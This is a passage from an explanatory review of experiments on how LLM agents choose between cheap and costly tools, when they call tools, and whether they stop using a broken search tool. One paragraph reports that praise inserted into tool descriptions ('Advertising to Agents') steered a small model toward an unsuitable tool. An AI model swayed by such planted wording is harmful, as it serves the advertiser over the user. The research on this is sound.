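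An agent could score higher than the scripts, because it can adapt while they follow fixed plans. Each task also has a reference solution that fits the budget, but the researchers wrote these solutions knowing where the answers were, so they show the best result possible with hindsight. We don't know the best possible score for an agent that has to find out where the answers are. The agents' scores of 3.6% to 7.3% are poor compared with the scripts' scores, but their distance from 100% overstates how badly the agents chose.

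The Up group is also less demanding than it sounds, because it includes 53 tasks for which the small model would have been good enough. The budget allows the frontier model on these too, so a script that always uses the frontier model passes them all. The success rate therefore doesn't reflect unnecessary use of the frontier model.

Wu and colleagues also tested four coding agents that worked with files in a workspace, and these scored far higher, with Econ between 44.6% and 53.6%. The best, Claude Code running Opus 4.8, passed 54% of the Up group and 96% of the Save group. Their costs can't be compared with the other agents' costs, because the researchers calculated them afterwards from running time and the number of files changed. The agents saw a separate price list, and every run stayed below the limit, so their scores measure only accuracy. The scores show that a capable model can answer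 most of the Save questions from the evidence provided, but not that it would do so at low cost.

### Finding the cheapest route

In EcoAgent-Bench, an agent has to both judge evidence and manage money, and a failure could come from either. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) isolates money management by making every route lead to the same result, so that only the price differs.

The tasks come from travel planning, such as choosing a hotel or a restaurant. The agent must identify the user's preferences, search for candidates, filter them in several steps and pick one. Each step has its own tool, and composite tools do several consecutive steps in one call. Single-step tools have random prices between 15 and 25. A composite tool costs the sum of its parts plus or minus a random amount, so it may be cheaper or more expensive than calling the single-step tools separately.

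Suppose a task has three steps, and the tools for them cost 18, 22 and 20 (all prices here are invented). Buying the steps separately costs 60. If a composite tool for the first two steps costs 37, using it with the single tool for the third costs 57. If a composite tool for the last two steps costs 45, using it with the single tool for the first costs 63. There are up to 15 ways to divide a task with five steps, and up to 127 with eight. These counts leave out a tool that does the whole task in one call, which the researchers excluded.

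On five-step tasks, GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence 95.5% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 59.8%. GPT-4o did so 13.7% of the time, little better than the 10.8% of a simple script that picks the tool with the lowest average cost at each step, yet it completed 90.3% of the tasks. GPT-5's rate fell below 75% on eight-step tasks. Models that listed more of the possible routes in their plans did better, and all the models listed a smaller share as the tasks grew longer.

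Exact match counts a route that costs one unit too much as a complete failure. Models did better when Liu, Qian and colleagues widened the price differences between routes by increasing the random part of the composite prices, so many of the errors probably involved routes of similar price. Gemini's remaining waste came mostly from repeated or extra calls rather than bad route planning. Its excess cost averaged 0.312, slightly worse than the simple script's 0.269, but drops to 0.015 when the runs with such calls are excluded.

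The models had more trouble when conditions changed midway. After an unannounced price change, GPT-5's rate of exact matches fell by about 20 percentage points and Gemini's by almost 40. In the hardest version of this test, GPT-5 reached only 34.9%. When the environment instead withdrew a tool and notified the agent, both models lost only about 5 to 10 points, even though withdrawals changed the cheapest route more (by an average of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for price changes). This suggests that the models have more difficulty noticing a price change than planning again afterwards.

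CostBench covers only part of the choice between fast and slow tools, because its tools are all equally accurate and its simulation leaves out latency and random failures. An agent could get a perfect score without being able to tell when a better answer is worth paying for. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* uses a related design in which each query has a hard budget, and the available tools and their prices change between queries.

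### Paying now to make later tasks cheaper

An action that takes extra time and money now, such as writing a reusable script, can also save both later if similar tasks come up. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether agents wait for signs of repetition before writing such a script.

In one experiment, 60 items of eight types arrive one at a time, and the agent may build at most three tools. Each tool earns a point for the current item and for every later item of the same type. Three common types make up 85% of the items on average, and five rare types make up the rest. The agent knows that there are eight types but not how common each one is. At least one rare type always appears among the first three items, so an agent that builds at every opportunity wastes at least one of its three tools. A better plan is to wait until a type appears a second time before building a tool for it.

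Wang and Xu presented the same 24 sequences in four versions. In the most abstract version, the items are coloured balls and the agent writes "keep" or "pass". In the second, the items are mathematics problems, and the agent claims a type through a tool call without writing code. The third requires a Python function with each claim, but the quality of the code doesn't affect the score. In the full version, the agent has to write and run working scripts. The table shows the share of tools that each model built the first time it saw a type.

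| Model | Coloured balls | Claims without code | Claims with code | Working scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models waited in the task with coloured balls but acted early when they had to write scripts. In the ball task, Opus explained one early pass by writing that it was still gathering information. In the script task, it started writing a script for the first problem and didn't mention the limit on tools until it had one tool left.

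Building early may have been sensible given what the agents knew. Wang and Xu simulated sessions in which any mix of frequencies was equally likely, a reasonable assumption for an agent that knows only the number of types. Building at the second appearance earned 37.0 points on average and building at the first earned 36.7, so waiting gained almost nothing. On the sequences used in the experiment, the averages were 43.0 and 34.6, but the agents didn't know that the designers had arranged the sequences this way. The same model also handled the same sequence differently depending on whether it had to write code, which is more revealing than the early building itself.

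The eagerness also had a modest effect on the score. With three tools allowed, Haiku scored 37.5 points per session with coloured balls and 32.7 when it had to supply code, while choices made with perfect hindsight would have scored 49.7. With five tools allowed, Haiku scored 51.0 with coloured balls and 51.5 with code.

In a further test with Haiku alone, Wang and Xu charged for each tool. Building a tool for 24 points is a clear loss, because an agent could expect only about 13 more items of a type it had just seen for the first time. In the abstract version, which used coloured balls and allowed three tools, Haiku built on 22.7% of first appearances when tools were free and on 5.7% when they cost 24 points. When it had to write code, the rate stayed at about 98%. Wang and Xu conclude that Haiku is sensitive to price in the abstract version but not in the coding version. But Haiku still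 made losing purchases in the abstract version, though later than when tools were free. It lost 33.4 points per session there and 38.5 with code, while an agent that bought nothing would have lost nothing.

Wang and Xu also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on the coloured-ball version. Its share of first-sight purchases fell from 74% to 6%, and stayed equally low when coins, arrows or potions replaced the balls. On mathematics problems the training made no clear difference, even when the model didn't have to write any code. The trained model built a tool at first sight 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the untrained model.

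They suggest that training on coding problems is to blame. These problems are usually unrelated and rewarded separately, so a script has no value once the model has solved the current one. This explanation is plausible but untested. The version with code also adds instructions to write a function that really works, so the code is not the only difference between the versions. The GPT results are also weaker than they look from the percentages, because both GPT models ran with reasoning turned off and GPT-5.4-mini built no script in 13 of its 24 full sessions.

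### Names and order

An agent may pick the cheap tool because of its price, but the tool's name or its place at the top of the list may also influence the choice. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) measured how strong such influences can be in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*. In records of 367,174 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, they found 169 named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters among them.

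The experiment, published in October 2026, used five models from different companies and five everyday tasks, such as sending an email or getting a weather report. The candidate tools all did the same job and differed in one field at a time (server name, tool name, description or parameters). The researchers varied the tools' order so that each appeared equally often in each position.

Parameters had the largest and most consistent effect. When two email tools differed only in whether the recipient field was named `to` or `recipient_id`, the models chose the `recipient_id` tool in 1% to 10% of trials. When the alternative name was `receiver`, they chose that tool in 35% to 51% of trials, so they weren't simply avoiding an unfamiliar word. The name `recipient_id` suggests an account number, while the user's request contained an email address. The preference largely disappeared once Li, Qiao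 and Gao added the same explanation of the field to both tools.

The models were therefore making a sensible guess from too little information, but that guess could lead them to ignore the user's request. In another test, the user asked to copy a second person on an email, and only one of two email tools could do so. All five models chose the right tool every time when that tool's recipient field was named `to`. When the field was named `recipient_id`, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials and picked the tool that couldn't send the copy in the rest.

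A tool's position in the list mattered most when little else distinguished the tools. When two tools for placing an order differed only in server name or tool name, all five models chose the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. When two email tools differed in all four fields, parameter names had a stronger effect than position for the four models with precise estimates. Favoring the first tool is harmless when the tools are equivalent, but it can distort a test of price sensitivity if the experimenter always lists the cheaper tool first or if the price differences are too small to outweigh position. The models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum, so models that reason before choosing may be less affected.

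*BiasBusters* (2025) tested seven models on equivalent tools and found that they either repeatedly chose one provider or favoured tools that came early in the list. The best predictor of their choice was how closely a tool's name and description matched the request. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) added praise such as "world-class" to descriptions. With repeated praise, one small model selected a tool whose numeric limit was too low for the job 51% of the time, up from 16%. Agents gave checkable claims no more weight than praise, so a truthful statement that a slow tool is more accurate may do no more to get it selected than an empty boast would. The paper recommends listing capabilities and limits in structured fields and randomizing the order of tools.

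### Separating price from wording

This problem affects the priced experiments to different degrees. In EcoAgent-Bench, the expensive research tool is always named `deep_research_agent` and always costs 260, so an agent that avoids it could be reacting to the name or the price. Liu, Qian and colleagues drew new prices for every query, so no name was consistently cheap. Wang and Xu changed the price of building a tool while keeping the sequence of items the same, but only with Haiku.

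No published experiment appears to have varied the price or speed of interchangeable tools together with their wording and order while letting the model choose between them. Li, Qiao and Gao recorded which tool a model called without running it, and they did not vary price or latency. *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) covers equivalent tools that differ in speed and quality, but a router outside the model picks between them. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) varies the price of a call, but the model only decides whether to call a single tool.

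The gap matters because choosing the tool that best matches the request can't give the right result when prices differ. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tools that each add a separate value to a task. Suppose a highly relevant tool adds 0.6 of value and costs 4 units, while a less relevant one adds 0.4 and costs 1. If each unit of cost has to bring at least 0.2 of value, only the less relevant tool is worth using, since it brings 0.4 per unit and the other brings 0.15. But any rule based only on relevance that selects the less relevant tool must also select the more relevant one.

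The closest existing design for the missing experiment is *PriceBench* (2026), which had 23 language models choose between two hotel listings at a time and estimated how much weight each model gave to price and to review scores. Over the same 3,600 choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and the small model Phi-4 Mini averaged $393. Dividing a model's weight on review scores by its weight on price gives the extra amount it will pay for a better score.

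The same method would work for tools. Li, Qiao and Gao already estimate the probability that a model picks tool *i* as proportional to exp(*βx<sub>i</sub>* + *γ<sub>i</sub>*), where *x<sub>i</sub>* indicates the wording of the field they changed and *γ<sub>i</sub>* is the advantage of the tool's position in the list. Adding prices *p<sub>i</sub>* to the experiment would change the expression to exp(*βx<sub>i</sub>* + *γ<sub>i</sub>* − *αp<sub>i</sub>*), where *α* is the model's sensitivity to price. The ratio *γ*<sub>1</sub>/*α* is then the price difference that would cancel the advantage of being first in the list rather than last, and *β*/*α* is the price difference that would cancel the advantage of better wording. If either amount is large compared with the price differences in a benchmark, the benchmark's scores partly reflect how its designers named and ordered the tools.

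## Experiments that separate what agents know from what they do

An agent that chooses badly between tools may have misjudged what it could answer without help, misjudged the results it received, or judged both correctly but failed to act on its judgement. On the bridge question, it might wrongly believe that it remembers the reopening date, mistake a planned date for the actual one, or recognize that the headlines are useless and then search for more of them. Any of these failures could explain why GPT-5.4 declined to answer in EcoAgent-Bench without trying deep research. Several experiments from 2026 measure an agent's judgements separately from its actions.

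### Whether the agent knows it needs help

*To Call or Not to Call* tested seven models with two tools, web search and a calculator, on three tasks each. Every model attempted every question three times: without the tool, with an instruction to use it, and with a free choice. A model has a *true need* for the tool if its unaided answer scores below an acceptable level. The tool's *true utility* is the model's score when instructed to use it minus its score without it, and can be negative. *Affordability* applies when the model is limited to *K* calls, which should go to the *K* questions with the largest gains.

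A model can need help with a task without benefiting from a tool. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in the study, solved 18% of a set of large-number word problems by itself but only 2% with a calculator, because it often failed to use the calculator correctly. It still called the calculator on 97% of them. A tool can also make a good answer worse. When asked what it knew about "Sky Blue", GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and made no factual errors. After a web search, it wrote about Coventry City football club instead, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

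That question comes from the main search task, in which the model writes a paragraph about each of 500 names from real chat logs. Another model splits the paragraph into claims and checks them on the web, and the score is the share of claims that are correct. The table shows GPT-5.5's results on this task and four others. GPT-5.5 is the only proprietary model in the study. The last column gives the score from picking the better of the forced and unaided answers for each question. The percentages in brackets are the shares of questions on which the model called the tool, or should have.

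| Task | Without the tool | Always using it | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing entities (search) | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| Users' factual questions (search) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
| Short factual questions (search) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| Word problems (calculator) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 (4%) |
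| Products of several numbers (calculator) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |

On the entity task, the gap between 0.85 and 0.94 can't all be attributed to poor judgement, because the hindsight score is partly luck. GPT-5.5 ran at a setting that makes its answers vary between attempts, and the hindsight score takes the better of two attempts. If search made no difference and each attempt independently had an 85% chance of being right, taking the better one would give 1 − 0.15², or about 98%, even though choosing well would gain nothing. The true effect is smaller because real attempts are not independent, as a question that is hard once tends to be hard again. A second set of answers without search would show how large the effect is, since any gain from taking the better of two unaided answers must be luck. The six open models ran at a setting that removes most of this variation, so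 their gaps are somewhat easier to interpret.

A fairer baseline is a model that searches equally often but at random. On the entity task, searching on a random 32% of questions would also have scored about 0.85, so GPT-5.5's choices about when to search added nothing measurable. On the short factual questions, where forced searching lowered the score, searching on a random 49% would have scored about 0.61. GPT-5.5 scored 0.66, which suggests some ability to tell when search would help, although the set has only 314 questions.

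GPT-5.5 used the calculator on 66% of the multiplication problems but needed it on only about 1%. The calculator was free and gave correct results, so the extra calls were a harmless precaution.

Some models seemed to follow a habit. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched on the entity task, even though searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. Llama 3.2 3B searched every time. When asked whether they needed help, without a description of the tool, the models gave answers that changed with the wording of the question and often matched neither the true need nor the model's own decision about whether to call the tool.

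For the analysis of affordability, the researchers stated a price per call and a total budget of 10,000 dollars. They then kept the first *K* calls that a model made and compared their value with that of the best *K* calls among all the questions. But the model saw the questions one at a time, in an order it did not choose, and could not know whether a later one would need search more. If it made 150 worthwhile calls when the budget covered 50, the analysis kept the first 50. A low score therefore reflects the order of the questions as well as the model's priorities. Most of the open models also made more calls than the prompt allowed, even when it included the number left, which is better evidence of trouble with budgets.

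### A signal inside the model

A model may hold information about its own limits that it doesn't use when deciding whether to call a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, looked for such information in six open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 kinds of task at three levels of difficulty. Some tasks test whether the model can do a calculation, some whether it can recall a fact, and some whether it can follow a long procedure without mistakes. An easy question asks for the capital of France, while a hard one is about an invented place that no model could have learned about.

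The models called tools far more often than they needed to. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly reduced the number of calls but also removed useful ones. On average across the six models, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points for each call saved on an easy task and by 32 points for each call saved on a hard task.

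Sun and colleagues then recorded each model's internal activations just before it began to write. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from these activations whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

To show that the signal was usable, they had the probe choose the opening words of the model's reply. If the probe predicted that the model did not need a tool, the reply began "I can solve this directly without using a tool"; otherwise it began by stating that a tool was necessary. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 69.7% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose for Llama 3.3 70B.

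"Already know" in the title is a strong description of this result. The researchers trained the probe on 900 tasks for which they had checked whether the model succeeded, and the activations also encode simple features of the question, such as the length of its numbers. At one comparable setting, with slightly under half a call per task, a second probe trained only to tell easy tasks from hard ones reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may rely partly on surface signs of difficulty. When they applied it without retraining to six sets of ordinary search questions, it ranked pairs correctly only 67% to 80% of the time.

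The models can also report part of this information when asked. In a test with Qwen3-4B, the model's answer to "can you solve this without tools?" controlled the opening words in place of the probe. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1%, compared with 90.4% for the probe. So when the model ordinarily decides whether to call a tool, it seems to make poor use of information it could have stated.

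*To Call or Not to Call* also trained classifiers on the models' internal activations. For most of the open models, these classifiers predicted whether the model needed the tool better than the model's own statements did. Predicting whether the tool would help was harder, because a classifier would also have to predict the tool's output and the model's skill in using it. The study reports that the need classifier improved results under a limited budget, but the classifier had an advantage because it ranked all the questions before making any calls, while the model had to take them in order.

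### Weighing the odds

An agent that knows its chances of success must still weigh them against the time or money that checking would take. *Calibrate-Then-Act* tested this step by giving the agent those probabilities. All the experiments used one small open model, Qwen3-8B.

For the box game described earlier, the researchers used three boxes and ran 100 games with and without telling the model the probability that each box held the prize. They compared the model's moves with those of the optimal algorithm, not with the faulty rule in the paper's text.

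| Condition | Games matching the optimal policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No odds, no reasoning before acting | 11% | 0.441 |
| No odds, with reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Odds supplied, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Odds supplied, with reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Optimal policy | 100% | 0.649 |

The rise from 23% to 94% shows that Qwen3-8B can weigh a probability against a cost when it has both numbers and is allowed to reason. The 23% doesn't show that it weighed them badly, because no player without the odds could have followed the optimal policy except by luck. The third row is more informative, because the model had all the numbers it needed and still chose badly when it had to act without reasoning.

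In the question-answering task, the researchers could not give Qwen3-8B its true odds of answering each question correctly from memory, so they asked the model how confident it was. These estimates were off by 62 percentage points on average. Rescaling them using questions with known answers cut the average error to 3 points. When the researchers put the corrected estimates in the prompt, the average reward on 1,000 questions about obscure facts rose only from 0.283 to 0.293, a difference small enough to be chance.

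Qwen3-8B answered 22.6% of the questions correctly from memory and 57.8% after retrieving a document, and the discount factor for retrieving was spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.65. An agent that knew only these averages would retrieve when the discount factor was above about 0.39 and earn 0.26. An agent that knew exactly which questions it could answer would earn at least 0.36. Qwen3-8B therefore already had some sense of which questions it knew, and the corrected confidence moved it only about an eighth of the way to 0.36.

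Rescaling may have helped so little because it corrects confidence on average without necessarily distinguishing between questions. If a model states 90% confidence both for facts it knows and for facts it doesn't, rescaling can replace the 90% with a more accurate figure, but that figure is still the same for both. In the box game, the odds were exact and differed between boxes. The contrast between the two tasks suggests that estimating the chances is harder for this model than the arithmetic that follows.

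In a third task, the agent had to load a data file without knowing which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used, or how many header lines to skip. The file's name gave a clue, and the most likely guess for each property was right about two-thirds of the time. A test revealed one property for certain, while running the code without testing risked an error. Testing and running code each multiplied the reward by a discount, and the researchers varied the relative size of the two discounts. When running code reduces the reward only slightly compared with testing, the agent should sometimes run the code on a guess.

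Qwen3-8B tested first on every task, even when two runs of the code cost no more than a single test. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for the discounted result, raised its average reward from 0.229 to 0.259 and cut the number of tests per task from 2.67 to 2.13. But the trained model still tested first every time, whatever the prices. When the researchers added estimated odds for each format to the prompt, the model sometimes ran the code first, and did so more often when running code was cheap. Training with the odds in the prompt gave a reward of 0.268, only slightly above 0.259, so the odds changed the model's behaviour much more than its reward.

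### Judging a source useless and using it again

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether agents act on what they conclude about a tool. Each question came from HotpotQA and had its own library of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the facts needed to answer it. The agent had eight actions, and could use each to search, look up a word or answer. In some runs, the researchers broke the search tool without telling the agent, so that it returned paragraphs from other questions. The tool could fail throughout, recover after one to three failures, or start to fail at the third result. An agent that always gave up early or always persisted would therefore do badly in some runs.

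After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless. The agent in the original run never saw this exchange. Every model whose judgements they recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most of them also recognized a paragraph with needed facts 77% to 98% of the time when they first saw it, so they were not simply calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B recognized such paragraphs 57% of the time.

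The agents rarely acted on these judgements by stopping. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models tested answered at most 7% of questions: Qwen2.5-7B answered 3 of 122, Llama 3.1 8B 1 of 282, Qwen3-8B 1 of 292, Claude Haiku 4.5 1 of 284 and Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. Otherwise, they nearly always kept searching until they ran out of actions, leaving the question unanswered. When forced to answer at that point, Haiku was right on 114 of the 284 questions.

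This alone doesn't prove a failure to act. The basic prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions or explain that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and an agent that believes it can search indefinitely loses nothing by trying once more. The agents also had no way to know that a tool that had failed five times would never recover. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked them, again in a copy, to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered now. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, which may explain part of its behaviour. Llama 3.1 8B underestimated its chance of success if it answered now, but it still answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

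### Comparing decisions at the same step

An agent that answers more often after five useless results than after two may be responding to the evidence, or it may just be running short of actions. To separate the two, the researchers compared decisions at the same step in different runs. Suppose an agent has seen five results. In run A all five were useless. In run B the second was useful and the last three were useless. The measure is

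Δ = P(answer | every result so far useless) − P(answer | latest result useless, an earlier one useful),

averaged over decisions after three to six results. An agent that stops by the clock is equally likely to answer in both runs, so Δ is zero. An agent that gives up on a source after enough useless results in a row is more likely to answer in run A, so Δ is positive.

Without help, all four open models had a negative Δ, between −0.02 and −0.11, and a repeat with 300 new questions gave similar figures. A negative value can be justified, because an agent that has found something useful has a good reason to answer. The researchers therefore estimated the effects of useful and useless results separately. For the three smaller models, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by only 1 to 2 percentage points, so a growing run of failures had almost no effect.

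Zhang and colleagues then tried giving the agents the information they might have lacked.

- Permission to answer from memory changed little for two of the smaller models. Qwen3-8B began to answer too early. When the tool was due to recover after three failures, it answered on 55% of questions before seeing any real result.
- A stated limit on actions, with a counter, did get the smaller models to answer. But 51% to 79% of their answers with a broken tool came on the last permitted action. When the researchers doubled the limit to 16, the typical answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth, tool calls roughly doubled, and accuracy did not improve.
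- An instruction to stop after five useless results had a partial effect on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B answered early whatever they had judged.
- A running count of useless results, shown at every step, did not make the three smaller models stop on the count.

When calls carry no penalty and the tool might recover, it can be sensible for an agent to use every action it has and answer at the deadline. The smaller models with a stated limit were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, agents that the software forced to stop after five useless results. Waiting is clearly wasteful only when calls carry a penalty. In another version, the prompt set a penalty of 0.05 points per call and a reward of 1 point for a right answer, and the smaller models still waited for the deadline.

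Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the price much better. When the tool was broken, it answered 98.5% of the questions, typically on the seventh action. Its average accuracy over all conditions rose from 52% to 66%, though part of that gain came from formatting fixes made before this run. When it stopped still showed no clear link to the evidence. An agent can evidently do well by stopping at a reasonable time for reasons unrelated to its judgements, at least while the conditions stay the same.

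### A slower, costlier backup

In the basic experiment, the only alternative to the broken tool is answering from memory, and an agent might keep searching because it prefers evidence to a guess. To test escalation directly, Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second search tool, which used an intact copy of the library and never failed. The prompt described it as slower and more expensive than the ordinary search, and told the agent to prefer the ordinary search and use the backup when the results weren't useful. They ran this test on the four open models, and the table shows the results when the ordinary search failed throughout.

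| Model | Switched by the fourth action | Ever switched | Accuracy | Accuracy with forced switching | Accuracy when ordinary search works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 33% | 5% | 22% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 62% | 23% | 29% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 79% | 37% | 48% | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 99% | 60% | 60% | 68% |

The two Qwen3 models usually switched to the backup after the first useless result, as the prompt suggested. On two-thirds of the questions, Llama 3.1 8B never tried the backup, although it recognized the useless results and had an instruction that covered this situation. Its accuracy dropped from 50% with a working search to 5%.

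The same-step measure, adapted to count either switching or answering as leaving, was close to zero or negative for all four models. This is not a flaw in Qwen3-32B, because it leaves at the first bad result, before further failures could affect its decision. Leaving at once is usually right when a reliable alternative exists. The measure is more informative for Llama, which mostly stayed and did not become more likely to leave as failures accumulated.

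Under forced switching, the software disabled the ordinary search after five useless results. This quadrupled Llama's accuracy, but five wasted searches leave only three actions, two for the backup search and one to answer. Since most of these questions need facts from two paragraphs, both backup searches usually have to succeed. A lower threshold would probably have helped more in this setting, where switching does not lower the score.

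The prompt that stated the limit on actions also allowed the agent to answer from memory, and it had an unexpected effect. With this prompt, the share of questions on which Qwen3-8B used the backup at least once fell from 79% to 37%, and it answered 44% of questions without trying the backup. Its accuracy barely changed, going from 37% to 35%. The design can't show whether the limit or the permission was responsible, but text meant to help the agent manage its actions led it to skip the slow tool when it needed it.

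The experiment can't show whether an agent would weigh a high price against a likely gain, which is the hard part of choosing between fast and slow tools. The backup was described as slower and more expensive, but using it caused no real delay and didn't lower the agent's score. Switching to it was therefore always correct once the ordinary search had permanently failed.

### Letting the software make the decision

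If an agent judges results correctly but doesn't act on its judgements, the harness can act on them instead. Under the enforced rule, the harness prompts the agent to judge whether each result is useful. After the agent judges five in a row useless, the harness removes the search actions, so the agent can only answer.

Average accuracy rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. With a permanently broken tool, Haiku's accuracy rose from 0% to 38%. Doubling the permitted number of actions did not change when agents typically stopped, but changing the stated limit moved their typical stopping point to the new deadline.

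Some of this gain comes from making the agent answer before it runs out of actions. As a control, the researchers replaced the agent's judgements with random ones, keeping the share of "useless" verdicts the same. The random judgements produced about three-quarters of the improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, just over half for Llama 3.1 8B and a fifth for Qwen3-8B. Checking how many words the result shared with the question worked about as well as using the agent's own judgement, so the software could have applied the rule without a judgement from the model.

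The threshold of five was suited to tools that recovered after at most three failures. When the tool recovered only after five, the rule forced an answer just before the tool would have returned useful results. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 41% to 20%, and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%. A designer using such a rule has to know roughly how long the real tool's failures last.

Asking for a judgement after every result also adds three to five short model calls per question. If each were priced like a tool call, these calls would cancel the benefit. The researchers avoided most of them by using a program to look for the judgement in the short thought the agent wrote before each action. This worked for three of the four open models, but not for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom wrote its judgement down.

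### A partial exception

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without prompting, partly adjusted when it stopped to fit the evidence. Zhang and colleagues had not saved most of Sonnet's judgements, so they compared runs in which the tool was broken from the start with runs in which it broke at the third result. At the same step, Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had been broken from the start (95% interval 5 to 18 points). For Haiku, the difference was −2 points.

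Sonnet still wasted many calls. With a permanently broken tool, the enforced rule took effect on 65 of 100 questions. On 29 of those 65, Sonnet without the rule had used up all its actions without answering. Haiku had done so on 282 of 284. The rule raised Sonnet's accuracy with the broken tool from 40% to 51%, but Sonnet's average gain across all six conditions was about 2 points and could have been due to chance.

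Sonnet ran without its reasoning mode, and so did the Qwen3 models in most of the tests. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B gave an answer on 97% of questions when the tool was broken, up from 11%. But when the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions, so it had mostly become quicker to give up on the tool.

The seventh agent, Search-R1, was trained by reinforcement learning to search. After five useless results, it answered on 18% of questions, more often than the five models above. But it also called 89% of genuine results useless, so its judgements reveal little.

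### Which explanation fits which models

Qwen3-8B is the only model these experiments tested for all three faults. Its stated confidence in its own knowledge was off by 62 points, but it recognized irrelevant results almost perfectly. It could weigh a chance against a price when given the exact odds and allowed to reason. With reasoning off, it almost never acted on a run of useless results. Much of what looks like a separate failure to act may therefore come from choosing the next action without reasoning. Reasoning isn't a complete remedy, because even with it on, Qwen3-8B was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures than after a shorter one at the same step.

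The evidence for poor self-knowledge covers the most models: Qwen3-8B, the six open models in *To Call or Not to Call* and, less securely, GPT-5.5, whose results depend on the hindsight score. The probe experiments complicate this explanation, because all six models that Sun and colleagues tested carried a usable signal of whether they needed a tool, but their decisions did not reflect it. Failure to act on knowledge is clearest in Llama 3.1 8B, which kept using a broken tool despite correct judgements, an explicit instruction and a working backup. Claude Haiku 4.5 looked nearly as bad until the prompt mentioned a price, so it may mostly have lacked information about the task.

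The experiments are weakest at testing whether agents misjudge evidence. An unrelated paragraph is easy to dismiss, but the four open models also dismissed harder material. When Zhang and colleagues gave them the question's own pages with the key sentences removed, they called the pages useless between 76% and 97% of the time. None of the broken tools was designed to return a plausible wrong answer, such as the bridge's planned reopening date. An agent that believed such an answer would have no reason to escalate, so it would stop early instead of late.

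For the strongest models, the evidence doesn't establish any of the three. It consists of GPT-5.5's modest results on choosing when to search, and results from Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 questions. Zhang and colleagues used two newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol, but only to label other agents' judgements.

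## Experiments with a running clock

Zhang and colleagues told agents that the backup search was slow, but using it caused no actual delay. The experiments below account for time by running a real clock, simulating delays, or comparing recorded response times with a deadline. They test whether agents can tell how much time has passed, whether they act on that information, and how much a faster model gains when time is short.

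### How time differs from money

In the priced experiments, an agent could usually deliberate for as long as it liked between purchases, because only its actions had a price. Under a time limit, deliberation and tool calls use up the same budget. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write the total for a task as

total time = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *d<sub>i</sub>*,

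where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the time the model spends writing in step *i*, including any reasoning, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the delay of the tool it then calls. If the tools take much longer than the writing, the number of steps that fit into a budget depends almost entirely on the tools. A faster model then gains little, and the agent should choose each call with care. If the writing takes much longer, a time limit is in effect a limit on how much the model can write, and a faster model gets more steps.

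Suppose a small model spends 2 seconds writing at each step, a large one spends 8, and each has 600 seconds in total (the numbers are invented).

| Tool delay | Complete steps, small model | Complete steps, large model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 75 |
| 10 seconds | 50 | 33 |
| 50 seconds | 11 | 10 |

With instant tools, the small model gets four times as many steps as the large one. With tools that take 50 seconds, it gets only one more step, so it must be nearly as good as the large model at each step to outperform it.

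The sum is correct only if the model waits for each tool to finish before it continues. If the harness runs two 10-second tools at once, the user waits 10 seconds but pays for both. An agent can therefore sometimes save time by spending more money.

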